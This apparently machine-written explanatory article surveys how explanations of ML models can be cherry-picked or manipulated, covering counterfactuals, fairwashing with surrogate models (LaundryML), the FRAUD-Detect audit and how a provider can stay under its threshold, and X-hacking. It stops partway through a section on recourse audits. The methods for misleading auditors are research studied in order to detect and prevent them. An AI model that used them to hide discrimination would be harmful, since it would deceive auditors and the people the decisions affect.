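# Cherry-picking and manipulation of explanations when many explanations are valid

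## What does it mean for one model to have many valid explanations?

Machine-learning models help banks decide on loans and employers decide on job applicants. Many of these models are too complicated for a person to read, so researchers in explainable AI build tools that produce explanations, which are descriptions, made after the fact, of what a model's outputs in general or a single decision depended on. A single decision often has several accurate explanations, and whoever supplies them can choose which one to show.

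*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an invented case. Bob makes loan decisions with a model that uses an applicant's income, gender and years worked. The model rejects Alice, and she asks for an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law. Bob generates several explanations but gives her only one, which is that she would have got the loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. Alice gets a raise, applies again two years later and succeeds. But she would also have got the loan the first time if her application had said "male" and everything else had stayed the same. Bob had said he preferred explanations that change fewer features, which ranks the gender explanation first. He held it back because it would have shown that the decision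 depended on gender.

Everything Bob told Alice was true. He is the provider, the party that produces and discloses the explanation. An auditor is an outside party that checks explanations, and one who tested Bob's statement against the model would find that it holds.

### Explaining a model from the outside

Both statements about Alice are counterfactual explanations: they state which changes to an input would have changed the model's decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed them as a way to explain automated decisions without describing a model's internal logic. Their example is an applicant who earns £30,000 and would have received a loan at £45,000. To find a counterfactual, they keep the model f fixed and search for a new input x′ that minimises

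λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the real input, y′ is the output the person wants and d measures the distance between the two inputs. The first term pulls the search towards the wanted output, and the second keeps it close to the real person. The search raises the weight λ until the output is close enough to y′. Different random starting points can lead to different answers, and Wachter and colleagues suggest offering these as a varied set.

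The nearest counterfactual also depends on the distance function d. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. The network predicted a below-average result for one Black student with a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28. Under plain squared distance, the nearest counterfactual with an average prediction had a grade average of 5.3, an exam score of 28.9 and race changed to white. The researchers then repeated the search for the same student and network, but scaled each feature by how much it varies in the data and summed the absolute changes. This time the grade average stayed at 3.3, the exam score rose to 33.5 and race again changed to white.

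Researchers usually judge counterfactuals by three criteria. Proximity is the size of the total change, so a raise of €2,000 is closer than a raise of €20,000. Sparsity is the number of features that change, so the explanation that altered only Alice's gender is sparser than the one that altered her income and years worked. Plausibility is how much the counterfactual resembles realistic cases, which rules out a 20-year-old with thirty years of employment. These criteria can conflict. In a toy example from Hinns and colleagues, a 25-year-old who earns €25,000 could cross the decision boundary by earning €40,000 more and being ten years older, which is the closer option, or by being 45 years older on the same income, which is the sparser one.

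Another kind of explanation, the surrogate model, covers the whole model at once. A surrogate is a simple, readable model built to imitate a complex one, such as a decision tree of five yes-or-no questions that imitates a neural network. Its fidelity is the share of cases on which it gives the same output as the model it explains. A tree that agrees with the network on 95 of 100 applicants has a fidelity of 95 percent, regardless of which five applicants they disagree on.

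### Explaining a network from the inside

Surrogates and counterfactuals treat the model as a closed box, but researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the computations inside a neural network. They often express their explanations as circuits. A circuit is a subgraph of the network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a given behaviour. In a language model, the components are usually attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, and MLP blocks, which process the information at each position. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple copying task in which the model reads A B C D, later reads A B C again, and should continue with D. A circuit for this task is a set of heads, blocks and connections that is enough to produce the D.

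The main tool for finding circuits is activation patching. Researchers replace a component's activation (the numbers it computes) on one input with its activation on another, and measure the change in output. This takes three runs:

- In the clean run, the model processes the original prompt and the researchers store every activation.
- In the corrupted run, it processes an altered prompt that lacks the relevant signal, for example one with another letter in place of the first D.
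- In the patched run, it processes one of the two prompts again, but the researchers swap in a single component's activation from the other run.

If replacing one head's activation on the clean prompt with its activation from the corrupted prompt stops the model from producing D, that is evidence that the head is necessary for the copying. The reverse swap, which puts the head's clean activation into the run on the corrupted prompt, tests whether the head is sufficient to bring D back.

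A circuit's faithfulness is how much of the full model's behaviour it reproduces when everything outside it is corrupted. If the full model copies correctly on 100 prompts and the circuit alone does so on 90 of them, the circuit is 90 percent faithful by this simple measure. As with fidelity, more than one candidate can reach the same score. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that the choice of corruption may also change which circuit a search returns.

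### Many models for the same data, many explanations for the same model

Many different models can fit the same data, so some of the plurality arises before anyone tries to explain a model. The statistician Breiman (2001) named this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which witnesses to a crime report the same facts but give very different accounts of what happened. He gave the example of searching for the best linear equation that uses five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 possible sets of five, and many of the resulting equations will generally have an error within 1 percent of the lowest. The three equations he wrote out as an illustration use fourteen variables between them, and only one variable appears in more than one equation, so an analyst who wanted to know which variables matter would get a different list from each. Breiman also trained a small neural network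 100 times from different random starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

A Rashomon set is a group of models that perform about equally well on a task but differ internally. One example is all the decision trees whose accuracy on a loan dataset is within one percentage point of the best tree's. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) places two models h₁ and h₂ in the same set if they differ by no more than a fixed threshold ε on every performance measure considered. For accuracy, the condition is |Acc(h₁) − Acc(h₂)| ≤ ε. A larger ε or a shorter list of measures lets more models in, so the size of the set depends partly on a judgement about what counts as equally good.

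For some simple kinds of model, researchers can now list every member of the Rashomon set. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) presented the first complete enumeration for small decision trees on real datasets. Its algorithm uses mathematical bounds to rule out large regions of the search space that cannot contain a good tree. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) describes the memory and running time this computation still needs as immense, and proposes an approximation that regularly recovers almost the full set.

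The size of the effect depends on the problem. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, attributes the effect to noise. She once worked on predicting manhole fires in New York from maintenance records, and no sophisticated method beat a basic one. When the outcome is partly random given the inputs, many models perform about equally well. She expects a smaller effect when the input determines the answer, as with a photograph that either contains a chair or does not. Loan repayment is noisy, so lenders should expect to have many good models to choose from.

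Model multiplicity occurs when equally accurate models for the same task differ in their predictions for individuals or in their aggregate properties (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022, *Model Multiplicity*). For example, one model might approve Alice while another refuses her. Two models can also reach the same decision about the same person using different features, which *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls "decision-basis multiplicity". The evidence for this comes from explanation methods, and the paper cautions that a disagreement between explanations does not prove that the models work differently inside.

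The same model or decision can have several different explanations that all meet the stated criteria, which is called explanation multiplicity. In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023) show this by applying a range of counterfactual algorithms to one refused applicant in an Australian credit dataset. One algorithm changed only the applicant's bank account entry, while another changed all fourteen features, including sex.

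Two runs of the same method can disagree as well. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) exam ​ines SHAP, a widely used method that scores each feature by its contribution to a prediction. SHAP compares the model's output with and without a feature, across many combinations of the other features. Since the model needs a value for every feature, SHAP replaces the absent ones with values from a sample of other records, and a new sample changes the scores. On a large credit dataset, with a neural network and 100 records in each sample, the top-ranked feature differed in 42.9 percent of comparisons between two runs. The top feature was much more stable on two smaller datasets, where the usual one ranked first in about 96 to 97 percent of runs.

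Part of this disagreement is sampling noise, which a larger sample can reduce. Scores also depend on which population the provider samples from. Comparing Alice with all applicants measures something different from comparing her with approved applicants, and both sets of scores can be correct. More computing power can't determine which comparison to use, so the provider still has to choose.

Researchers use the term "explanation multiplicity" differently. Hwang and colleagues reserve it for differences between repeated runs of one procedure, which may include retraining the model. Ganesh and colleagues apply it to explanations that differ between the models of a Rashomon set. The broader definition above matches the usage of Hinns and colleagues, who hold the model and the case fixed and count differences both between methods and within a single method.

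Surrogates combine both sources of plurality. A surrogate is an explanation, but it is also a model fitted to the complex model's outputs. It therefore has its own Rashomon set, and a provider can search that set for a surrogate that makes a good impression.

### Selection, alteration and honest choice

Bob selected the explanation he gave Alice, disclosing one valid explanation because it suited him better than another. Goethals and colleagues stress that an explanation chosen this way is still technically correct. Hinns and colleagues use the stricter term cherry-picking when the disclosed explanation is not the top-ranked one under the provider's true specification, the full procedure that generates and ranks the candidates.

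In alteration, a provider tampers with the model or the data so that an explanation method gives a false picture. Researchers have modified biased classifiers so that LIME and SHAP, which both score features, return harmless-looking results. They have also altered saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a classifier, by making nearly invisible changes to the image. An auditor with enough access could in principle expose this by comparing the explanation with the model's real behaviour, but the same comparison would find nothing false in Bob's explanation.

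Even someone with no bad intent has to choose what to disclose, because a model may use hundreds of features and an explanation that listed them all would help no one. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) examines how US credit law handles this. A lender who refuses credit must give specific reasons, in practice no more than four, and may not leave out any principal reason. Neither the statutes nor the regulation defines "principal reason" precisely. The official commentary suggests choosing the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below either the average of people who only just passed or the average of all applicants. These two methods can produce different lists, and a lender could use either in good faith.

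An honest choice of explanation can produce the same result as deliberate selection. Barocas and colleagues report that some computer scientists design "actionable" explanations, which leave out changes that a person cannot make, to spare people useless advice. If Bob had adopted such a rule before he saw Alice's application, and had treated gender as something she could not change, his software could have produced exactly the sentence he gave her. The explanation would have omitted gender without anyone trying to hide it, and Alice would have been just as unaware of its role. The wording of an explanation is therefore weak evidence of how its provider arrived at it.

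So the most important question is when a true explanation misleads its recipient because of what the provider left out. Wachter and colleagues give part of the answer. A counterfactual that changes a person's race shows that the decision depended on race, but race may still have mattered if the counterfactual leaves it unchanged. In their law-school example, one network scored all the students, yet the final counterfactuals changed race for the Black students and not for the white students. A white student who saw only their own explanation would have had no grounds for concluding that the network ignored race.

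What the recipient needs the explanation for also matters. Wachter and colleagues list three uses: understanding a decision, contesting it and learning how to get a better result next time. Bob's explanation helped Alice with the last of these, since she followed it and got her loan, but it didn't help her contest the decision, because she had no reason to suspect that there was anything to contest. The harm came from Bob leaving her to infer that her income and experience had kept her from getting the loan. Someone who reads that a small circuit reproduces a network's behaviour may similarly infer that the rest of the network plays no part in it. A second circuit, just as faithful but made of different components, would undermine that inference without making the first report false.

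## What is fairwashing, and how does it use equally accurate models?

Fairwashing means giving a false impression that a model is fair by choosing or manipulating an explanation. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) introduced the idea with the example of a company that expects an audit. The company's model favours one group over another, and the company has to explain the model's decisions to an auditor or to its customers. Regulations that require explanations don't define precisely what makes one valid, so the company can train many surrogate models that imitate the real model fairly well, then hand over one that treats the two groups almost equally.

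Unlike Bob's explanation of Alice's rejection, which was true, a surrogate almost always gets some cases wrong. Someone can fairwash a model by choosing which cases those are.

### Building a fair-looking surrogate

The "suing group" is the set of people about whom the company must explain its decisions, such as a few thousand customers who complain together. The company runs its real model, the black box, on their records and notes each decision. It then trains the surrogate to reproduce those decisions, so the method doesn't require knowing how the black box works internally.

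Aïvodji and colleagues measure unfairness by demographic parity, which requires a model to give both groups the favourable decision equally often. If s is a sensitive attribute such as gender and ŷ = 1 is the favourable decision, unfairness is the gap between two rates:

|P(ŷ = 1 | s = 1) − P(ŷ = 1 | s = 0)|

A lender that approves 30 percent of men and 17 percent of women has an unfairness of 0.13. This measure does not account for whether the applicants would have repaid their loans.

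The surrogates in the study are rule lists. A rule list is a short series of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies settles the case, with a default answer for anyone whom no rule covers. One might read: if the applicant has a degree and is over 40, approve; otherwise, if the applicant has savings, approve; otherwise, refuse. The researchers' algorithm, LaundryML, looks for rule lists with a low value of

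(1 − β) · misclassification + β · unfairness + λ · K

Misclassification is the share of the suing group on which the rule list disagrees with the black box, so it equals one minus fidelity. K is the number of rules, and λ sets the penalty for each rule. The weight β runs from 0 to 1 and determines how much fidelity the company will give up for a smaller gap. At β = 0, the company searches honestly, in that it looks only for a short rule list that closely imitates the black box.

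Suppose two candidate lists have four rules each and λ is 0.005. List A has a fidelity of 0.95 and an unfairness of 0.13, while list B has a fidelity of 0.91 and an unfairness of 0.06. The search selects the list with the lower score. At β = 0, A scores 0.07 and B scores 0.11, so it selects A. At β = 0.5, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.095, so it selects B.

LaundryML produces many lists, because one list is rarely the best on both fidelity and fairness. It first finds the best-scoring list, which is the one with the lowest score. For each condition in that list, such as "has a degree", it then searches again with that condition forbidden. It repeats this process with every new list it finds. The company can then pick whichever of these plausible surrogates suits it, either by applying a further criterion or by reading them.

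### How well it worked

Aïvodji and colleagues tried this on two datasets that fairness researchers often use because of their known biases. Adult Income comes from the 1994 US census, and the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. ProPublica Recidivism contains records of offenders in Florida, and the task is to predict whether they will reoffend within two years. The sensitive attribute was gender for Adult Income and race for ProPublica Recidivism. For each dataset, the researchers trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, as the black box. They then used LaundryML to generate 50 rule lists for each combination of six β values and two λ values, for a total of 600 per dataset. From the lists that had at most half the black box's unfairness, they picked the one with the highest fidelity.

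| Dataset | Unfairness of the black box | Unfairness of the chosen surrogate | Fidelity of the surrogate | Importance rank of the sensitive feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.13 | 0.058 | 0.908 | from 2nd to last |
| ProPublica Recidivism | 0.17 | 0.080 | 0.748 | from 5th to 13th |

The last column comes from FairML, an auditing tool that ranks features by their influence on a model's predictions. An auditor who ran FairML on the Adult Income surrogate would have found gender ranked last, although it ranked second in the black box.

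The higher-fidelity result is the more worrying of the two. On ProPublica Recidivism, the surrogate disagreed with the black box about one person in four, so an auditor could reasonably reject it. A fidelity of 0.908 looks much better but leaves ample room to hide a gap of 0.13. If a black box approves 260 of 1,000 men and 130 of 1,000 women, a surrogate can remove the gap by approving 130 of the rejected women and copying every other decision. It still agrees with the black box on 1,870 of the 2,000 people, a fidelity of 93.5 percent.

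The researchers also considered the case where a single person complains. Here the surrogate only has to explain one decision, and they measured its unfairness among the tenth of the suing group most similar to that person. They examined 2,634 women in the Adult Income data whom the black box had rejected (it predicted a low income) and whose neighbourhoods had a gap above 0.05. At β = 0.1 they found a rule list that agreed with the black box's decision for 92.9 percent of these women. At β = 0.9 they found one for every woman, with no gap. For each of 285 rejected Black people in the recidivism data, they found a list that agreed with the decision and was at most half as unfair as the black box.

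These local results sound more alarming than the global ones, but the local test is easier to pass. A local surrogate has perfect fidelity by the study's definition if it matches the black box on the one person who complained. A rule list that rejected everyone in the neighbourhood would match that person's rejection and have no gap. The experiment therefore shows that a single explanation gives its recipient little protection even when it agrees with the black box's decision about her, but not that each of these women could have received a convincing account of how the black box treats people like her.

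Aïvodji and colleagues obtained similar results on Adult Income with other fairness measures and other kinds of black-box model. They present LaundryML as a proof of concept and do not claim to have found a company using it.

### Comparison with honest surrogates

A surrogate with a fidelity of 0.908 is suspicious only if an honest one would have had much higher fidelity. In the 2019 experiments, raising β lowered both unfairness and fidelity. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) measured this trade-off more systematically in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*. Instead of using a weighted score, they searched for the surrogate with the highest fidelity whose unfairness was no more than ε. They repeated the search for 300 values of ε to trace the best fidelity available at each level of unfairness.

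The follow-up tested rule lists, decision trees and logistic regressions (which add up weighted features) as surrogates for four types of black box, using four datasets and four fairness measures. Logistic regressions with less than half the black box's unfairness had fidelity above 92 percent on Adult Income, 96 percent on data from a Portuguese bank's marketing campaign, 90 percent on Taiwanese credit card data and 81 percent on COMPAS, which draws on the same Florida records as ProPublica Recidivism. Aïvodji and colleagues found that their fidelity was only slightly lower than that of logistic regressions trained without a fairness limit. A provider who submits the fairwashed version can therefore truthfully say that it imitates the black box almost as well as an honest surrogate of the same kind.

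The credit card result deserves less weight than the others because those black boxes had fairness gaps of only 0.01 to 0.04, so there was little unfairness to hide. COMPAS is the harder case. Its black boxes had demographic parity gaps of 0.24 to 0.28, and the surrogates' fidelity was lowest there.

### Why a second sample doesn't expose it

The surrogate could be tested on people the provider didn't know about. The company fitted it to the suing group, so it might imitate the original model poorly for anyone else. In the 2019 experiments, fidelity did tend to be slightly lower on new people. Aïvodji and colleagues tested this directly on a sixth of each dataset that they had set aside. The surrogates achieved similar combinations of fidelity and unfairness on these unseen people, and only a fraction of cases had a drop large enough to raise suspicion.

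Fairwashing a black box is the same task as training a fair classifier, except that the surrogate model learns from the black box's outputs instead of real outcomes. A dishonest company could therefore use existing methods for making a classifier's fairness hold up on new data. It could then keep using the same surrogate to justify unfair decisions it had not yet made.

An auditor might instead wait until the company updates its model and then check whether the old explanation still fits. To simulate this, the researchers built a surrogate for one black box and tested it against the other three. On Adult Income, with one of the fairness gaps limited to 0.05, a logistic regression built for a neural network had 95 percent fidelity to that network and 94, 95 and 93 percent fidelity to the other three models. Some surrogates did not transfer while staying within their fairness limits. All four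 models had learned from the same data, so a company that changed both its data and its model might find its old surrogate harder to reuse.

Aïvodji and colleagues conclude that fidelity, and changes in fidelity, are poor evidence of whether a provider has manipulated a surrogate. They propose measuring the opportunity for fairwashing instead, by finding the range of unfairness among all surrogates that reach a given fidelity, which form a Rashomon set. The risk is high if some of these surrogates are much less unfair than the black box. If they are all about as unfair as the black box, the provider has no fairer surrogate to pick.

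They calculated this range for logistic regressions that imitated a neural network, at fidelities between 70 and 98 percent. The range was wider on Adult Income than on COMPAS, which matches the earlier finding that fairwashing was easier on Adult Income. An auditor can use the range to see how much freedom a provider had, but not whether the provider used it, since an honest search could also find one of the fairer surrogates.

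### Looking for uneven errors

The follow-up ended by suggesting that a fairwashed surrogate might have low fidelity for particular subgroups. In 2022, Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues turned this idea into a test in *Washing The Unwashable* and examined what any such test can achieve.

Their argument starts from two rates. Let T be the share of people approved by the black box whom the surrogate also approves, and let F be the share of people rejected by the black box whom the surrogate approves by mistake. A perfect copy has T = 1 and F = 0. If the black box approves a fraction μ of a group, the surrogate approves μT + (1 − μ)F of it. Now suppose T and F are the same for both groups, so that the surrogate's errors don't favour anyone. Subtracting one group's approval rate from the other's gives

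gap of the surrogate = (T − F) × gap of the black box

Unless the surrogate copies the black box perfectly, T − F is less than 1 and the surrogate has a smaller gap. For example, if T = 0.8 and F = 0.05, a gap of 0.20 in the black box becomes 0.15 in the surrogate. The surrogate then understates the unfairness by a quarter, even though nobody manipulated it.

Shamsabadi and colleagues call this part of the difference irreducible and conclude that fairwashing can't be completely eliminated as long as the black box is unfair. That conclusion is stronger than the derivation supports, because the derivation applies only to surrogates whose error rates are equal across groups. If wrong approvals and wrong rejections cancel out within each group, the surrogate's approval rates match the black box's and the gap stays the same. The derivation does show that an auditor can't treat a smaller gap as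 proof of dishonesty. The researchers make the same point when they distinguish deliberate fairwashing from the involuntary kind caused by imperfect imitation.

The equation also works against the dishonest provider. As long as T is larger than F, evenly spread errors can shrink the gap but can't remove it. To get rid of the gap entirely, the surrogate has to make different errors for the two groups, for instance by approving many women whom the black box rejected while rejecting some men whom it approved. The test, called FRAUD-Detect, looks for this pattern. It has four steps:

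- The auditor takes the records of the suing group, together with the black box's decisions about them, and runs the surrogate on the same records.
- For each group separately, the auditor calculates T, F and the two corresponding rates for rejections.
- The auditor compares the two sets of rates with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, which is zero when they are identical.
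- If the divergence exceeds a chosen threshold, the auditor treats the surrogate as fairwashed.

The auditor does not need access to the black box, because the people who complained can supply their own data and the decisions they received. This suits companies that treat their models as trade secrets.

In experiments on three of the datasets above, the divergence rose as the surrogate's gap shrank. Halving the gap of decision trees that imitated a random forest on COMPAS quadrupled the divergence. The size of the change varied with the dataset and the black box, so an auditor can't apply a threshold from one case to another.

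Shamsabadi and colleagues also tested their detector against a provider who knows about the test and searches for the surrogate with the smallest gap that is still faithful and stays under the threshold. One black box for COMPAS had a gap of 0.214. With the threshold at 0.2, the provider could find an undetected surrogate with no gap. With the threshold at 0.1, the smallest gap it could achieve was 0.107. They describe their detector as robust based on such results, but even at 0.1 the provider had hidden half of the unfairness. With a lower threshold, the provider could hide less, but more honest providers would be flagged because their surrogates make somewhat uneven errors by accident.

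An auditor who has the group's records and the black box's decisions could also skip the surrogate and measure the real gap directly by comparing how often the black box approved men and women. FRAUD-Detect helps determine whether the provider also chose a misleading surrogate on purpose. A single rejected customer, or a member of the public who reads the explanation on a company's website, usually can't do either check because they see the surrogate but not the group's decisions.

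### Choosing the model for its explanation

A provider who hasn't settled on a model can choose one for its explanation, rather than choosing a surrogate for a fixed black box. *X-Hacking* (Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) names this practice after p-hacking, in which a researcher tries many statistical analyses and reports only those that give a significant result. An X-hacker trains many models, keeps those that perform well, and reports one whose explanation supports the desired conclusion. The X-hacker omits the other models, but the explanation is a real output of a standard method applied to the reported one, and there is no surrogate whose errors an auditor could compare.

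Their examples include a pharmaceutical company that wants to show its drug isn't linked to adverse outcomes and an organisation that wants to deny bias against a protected group. If a lender finds and uses an equally accurate model that truly relies less on gender, applicants may be better off. But patients gain nothing when the drug company reports a model that gives little importance to its drug, because the question was about the drug, not the model. Selecting the model misleads people when they take its explanation as a finding about the world, or as evidence that any good model would have given the same explanation.

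The search is easy to automate. AutoML software tries different ways of preparing the data, types of model and settings, and normally keeps the combination that predicts best. In the simpler form of X-hacking, the analyst runs this software as usual and looks through the results afterwards. Sharma and colleagues did this on 23 public datasets. For each one, they trained a random forest with default settings as a baseline and noted its most important feature according to SHAP, a feature-scoring method. They then ran an AutoML program for an hour and looked for models that were more accurate than the baseline but did not rank that feature in the top three.

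The researchers found no such model for about a third of the datasets. For a similar proportion, the feature had dropped out of the top three in almost every model that beat the baseline. On a heart disease dataset, several models that beat the baseline associated greater height with lower risk, while the baseline and other models showed a positive relationship or none. An analyst could publish a plot from one of the models that link height to lower risk and leave out the rest.

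This experiment probably makes the problem look somewhat larger than it is, for two reasons. A random forest with default settings is a modest standard to beat, so some of the "defensible" models may perform well below the best available. The SHAP scores also used a background sample of only 50 records, so some of the changes in rank may be sampling noise of the kind that Hwang and colleagues found, although an X-hacker could exploit that noise too.

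### Searching for accuracy and a convenient explanation together

The more elaborate form of X-hacking builds the desired explanation into the search. Sharma and colleagues wrote their own AutoML system that maximizes accuracy and minimizes the SHAP importance of a chosen feature. These goals can conflict, so the search returns a Pareto front, the set of models that no other model beats on one goal without losing on the other. For example, if three models have accuracies of 86, 85 and 84 percent and give gender an importance of 0.10, 0.02 and 0.05, the third drops out because the second is better on both goals, and the first two form the front. An analyst whose baseline was 84.5 percent accurate could report the second model and claim an improvement.

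The researchers tested the four most important features of each dataset, 92 features in all, and searched for 12 hours. They compared random sampling with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose the next model to try. Bayesian optimisation did better for most features, matching random sampling's best result three hours earlier on average. For the rest, random sampling was almost 55 minutes faster. The paper describes this as a threefold speed-up for susceptible features, but a three-hour lead doesn't by itself mean the search was three times as fast. Neither method found a defensible model for 20 of the 92 features.

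A separate comparison measured how quickly the directed search could find an accurate model with a more convenient explanation, meaning one in which the baseline's top feature dropped out of the top three. It succeeded within an hour on 15 of the 23 datasets and took less than six minutes on 14 of them. It needed three seconds on a breast cancer dataset, just over two minutes on one about credit approvals and 55 minutes on another credit dataset. Sharma and colleagues describe the directed approach as ten times faster on average, but the absolute times are more informative because that figure assumes an analyst who lets ordinary AutoML run for its full hour before looking at any results.

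### Which data are most exposed

How easily an explanation can be manipulated depends mainly on how much the features overlap. In simulated data with two closely related features, Sharma and colleagues could shift importance from one to the other without losing accuracy, because both gave the model much the same information. When they added noise so that the features had less in common, they could shift less importance. The importance of a feature was hard to change if its information appeared nowhere else in the data. The researchers argue that if all the features were completely independent, nobody could change the SHAP values without also changing the accuracy.

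This matters for claims about discrimination because other features often carry information about a sensitive one. If postcode largely tracks race in a lender's data, a model that uses postcode may be as accurate as one that uses race. The postcode model's explanation would give race little importance, but its decisions could still disadvantage the same people. Removing overlapping features before training would narrow the choice of models, but the analyst would have to decide which features to keep.

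Sharma and colleagues present no evidence that anyone has used X-hacking in practice, but they suggest several safeguards. Analysts could register their plans in advance, provided the plans cover every option the software is allowed to try. Reviewers could check whether the code matches the published description and the usual practice in the field. With access to the data, they could also train many plausible models, plot how their explanations vary and see where the reported one falls. An explanation at the far end of this distribution would be consistent with X-hacking, though an honest analyst could also get one by chance.

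That last check works best where X-hacking is difficult. If most good models give a feature high importance, a report that gives it almost none will stand out. But on the datasets where nearly every model that beat the baseline demoted the baseline's top feature, a model chosen because it did so would look typical. The reviewer would at least learn that the data don't determine which features matter, which is a reason to distrust any single model's explanation, whether or not someone picked it deliberately.

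## How can counterfactual explanations be manipulated?

Anyone with access to a model can easily test a counterfactual explanation, so a provider who wants to mislead people with counterfactuals has to use true ones.

Someone can leave the model unchanged and choose a convenient counterfactual from the many that exist, which takes hardly any technical skill. They can also train the model so that a standard search method returns convenient counterfactuals. This takes more skill, but it can mislead even an auditor who runs the search independently.

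### Choosing among true explanations

A provider has more explanations to choose from when the methods disagree more. In *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024) measured this disagreement on 40 datasets. For each dataset, they trained a random forest and a neural network, picked 200 cases and explained every case with ten counterfactual algorithms. They also ran SHAP and Anchors, which explains a decision with if-then rules, for a total of 192,000 explanations.

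One example is a 26-year-old woman in the Adult Income data whose predicted income is below $50,000. One algorithm found no counterfactual for her. Of the counterfactuals from the other nine, two changed her sex, four changed her race and three changed neither. Two of those three changed only her capital gains, from zero to 8,614. A provider whose model relied on sex and race could truthfully give her the capital-gains explanation.

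Brughmans and colleagues used two measures to test how freely a provider can choose which features an explanation mentions. Feature exclusion is the share of a dataset's features that at least one of the available explanations leaves out. Feature span is the share that at least one explanation includes. When the provider could choose among all ten counterfactual algorithms, exclusion averaged 99.6 percent for both random forests and neural networks, so the provider could nearly always avoid any one feature. Span averaged 62 percent for random forests and 63 percent for neural networks, and ranged from about 20 to 100 percent between datasets. It is therefore harder for a provider to include a particular feature than to exclude one.

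The 99.6 percent figure is less alarming than it sounds because it covers all features, including many that hardly affect the decision and that nobody would need to hide. It also takes features one at a time, so a provider who has one explanation that omits sex and another that omits race may still have none that omits both. Short explanations leave out most features anyway, and the sparsest of the ten algorithms changed only about 15 percent of them on average. The study doesn't measure how often a provider could hide a sensitive feature that the decision depended on heavily.

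Hinns and colleagues note that counterfactual methods disagree most when they optimise for different quality criteria. Methods that share a criterion can also disagree. Four of the ten algorithms were all designed to find counterfactuals close to the original case, yet on random forests, between 36 and 62 percent of the features in one algorithm's explanation were, on average, missing from those of the other three. The kind of model made almost no difference to the overall amount of disagreement.

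A provider can manipulate counterfactual explanations with only one algorithm. Goethals and colleagues point out that some algorithms return a different answer each time, so a provider can rerun one until it gets a result it likes. DiCE, a widely used algorithm, returns several counterfactuals at once, and the provider chooses among them. It also lets the provider specify in advance which features may change, so a provider can leave gender off the list.

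Barocas and colleagues describe other choices a lender makes before the search begins. To compare different changes, the lender has to decide how much income is equivalent to a year of employment. Based on their data, one lender might choose $5,000 and another $10,000, and the two could then give the same person different advice. The lender also has to decide which outcome to explain. A careful borrower may want a loan only if the interest rate is low. If the lender tells her that a higher income would get her a loan but doesn't mention that the rate would be high, she may conclude that no better rate is available. A lender could choose the rate that earns it the most and explain how to get a loan at that rate.

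Honest providers often have no firm basis for such choices, which gives dishonest providers an easy excuse. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2024) found that practitioners often use ad hoc rules of thumb when explanation methods disagree. According to Brughmans and colleagues, the practitioners in that study used the method they knew best.

### Why a provider would want to mislead

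Researchers have mostly studied providers who want to hide discrimination, but Goethals and colleagues describe several other motives, including avoiding blame. After a crash, the maker of a self-driving car could choose an explanation that points to human error rather than a design flaw, even if both contributed.

A provider might also choose explanations that spread its beliefs. Goethals and colleagues imagine an organisation that favours stricter immigration rules and has a model that predicts how well immigrants will integrate. It could publish explanations that mention language skills and employment, and hold back those that mention government support. Readers might then mistake a selective account of the model for a fact about immigration.

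Other providers might choose explanations to make money. A provider could tell a rejected job applicant that she would have got an interview if her CV had included Python, and show her an advertisement for a Python course next to the explanation. It could then choose explanations according to what advertisers pay. In healthcare, a hospital might prefer explanations that point to expensive treatments, while an insurer might prefer ones that point to cheap treatments.

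Finally, a provider could use explanations to deter applicants it doesn't want. It might tell the people it favours to ask for a slightly smaller loan, and tell everyone else to increase their income by a large amount. An auditor who checked only the model's decisions would miss the discrimination, because it is in the advice. All of these scenarios are hypothetical.

Companies can't avoid the conflict of interest by refusing to explain themselves, because EU law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted this right in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), better known as the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the CJEU, an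 Austrian court had already found that Dun & Bradstreet failed to give her the required information, but it was unclear what the firm had to do in practice. The explanation must enable her to understand and contest the decision, according to the CJEU's press release, *Automatisierte Bonitätsbeurteilung* (2025). The firm must explain its procedure and principles but doesn't have to disclose the algorithm, according to the Data Protection Hub's case note, *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025*. A company must therefore write an explanation for someone who may use it against the company. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) had already argued in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that this can't work with explanations generated after the fact, because the provider has an incentive to make its decision hard to contest and can choose among many explanations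 without anyone noticing.

Bordt and colleagues contrast this with cooperative settings, such as engineers debugging their own model, where everyone wants the most informative explanation. Many real cases, including Alice's, mix the two. Bordt and colleagues' argument applies most strongly to explanations people need in order to contest a decision, one of the purposes the CJEU named.

### Training a model to mislead the search

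An auditor who suspects that a provider gives some groups worse advice can compare recourse costs, meaning how large a change people must make to obtain the other decision. The auditor runs a counterfactual search for every rejected person and averages the costs for two groups: a protected group, such as women, and everyone else. The model passes if

|average cost for the protected group − average cost for everyone else| ≤ τ

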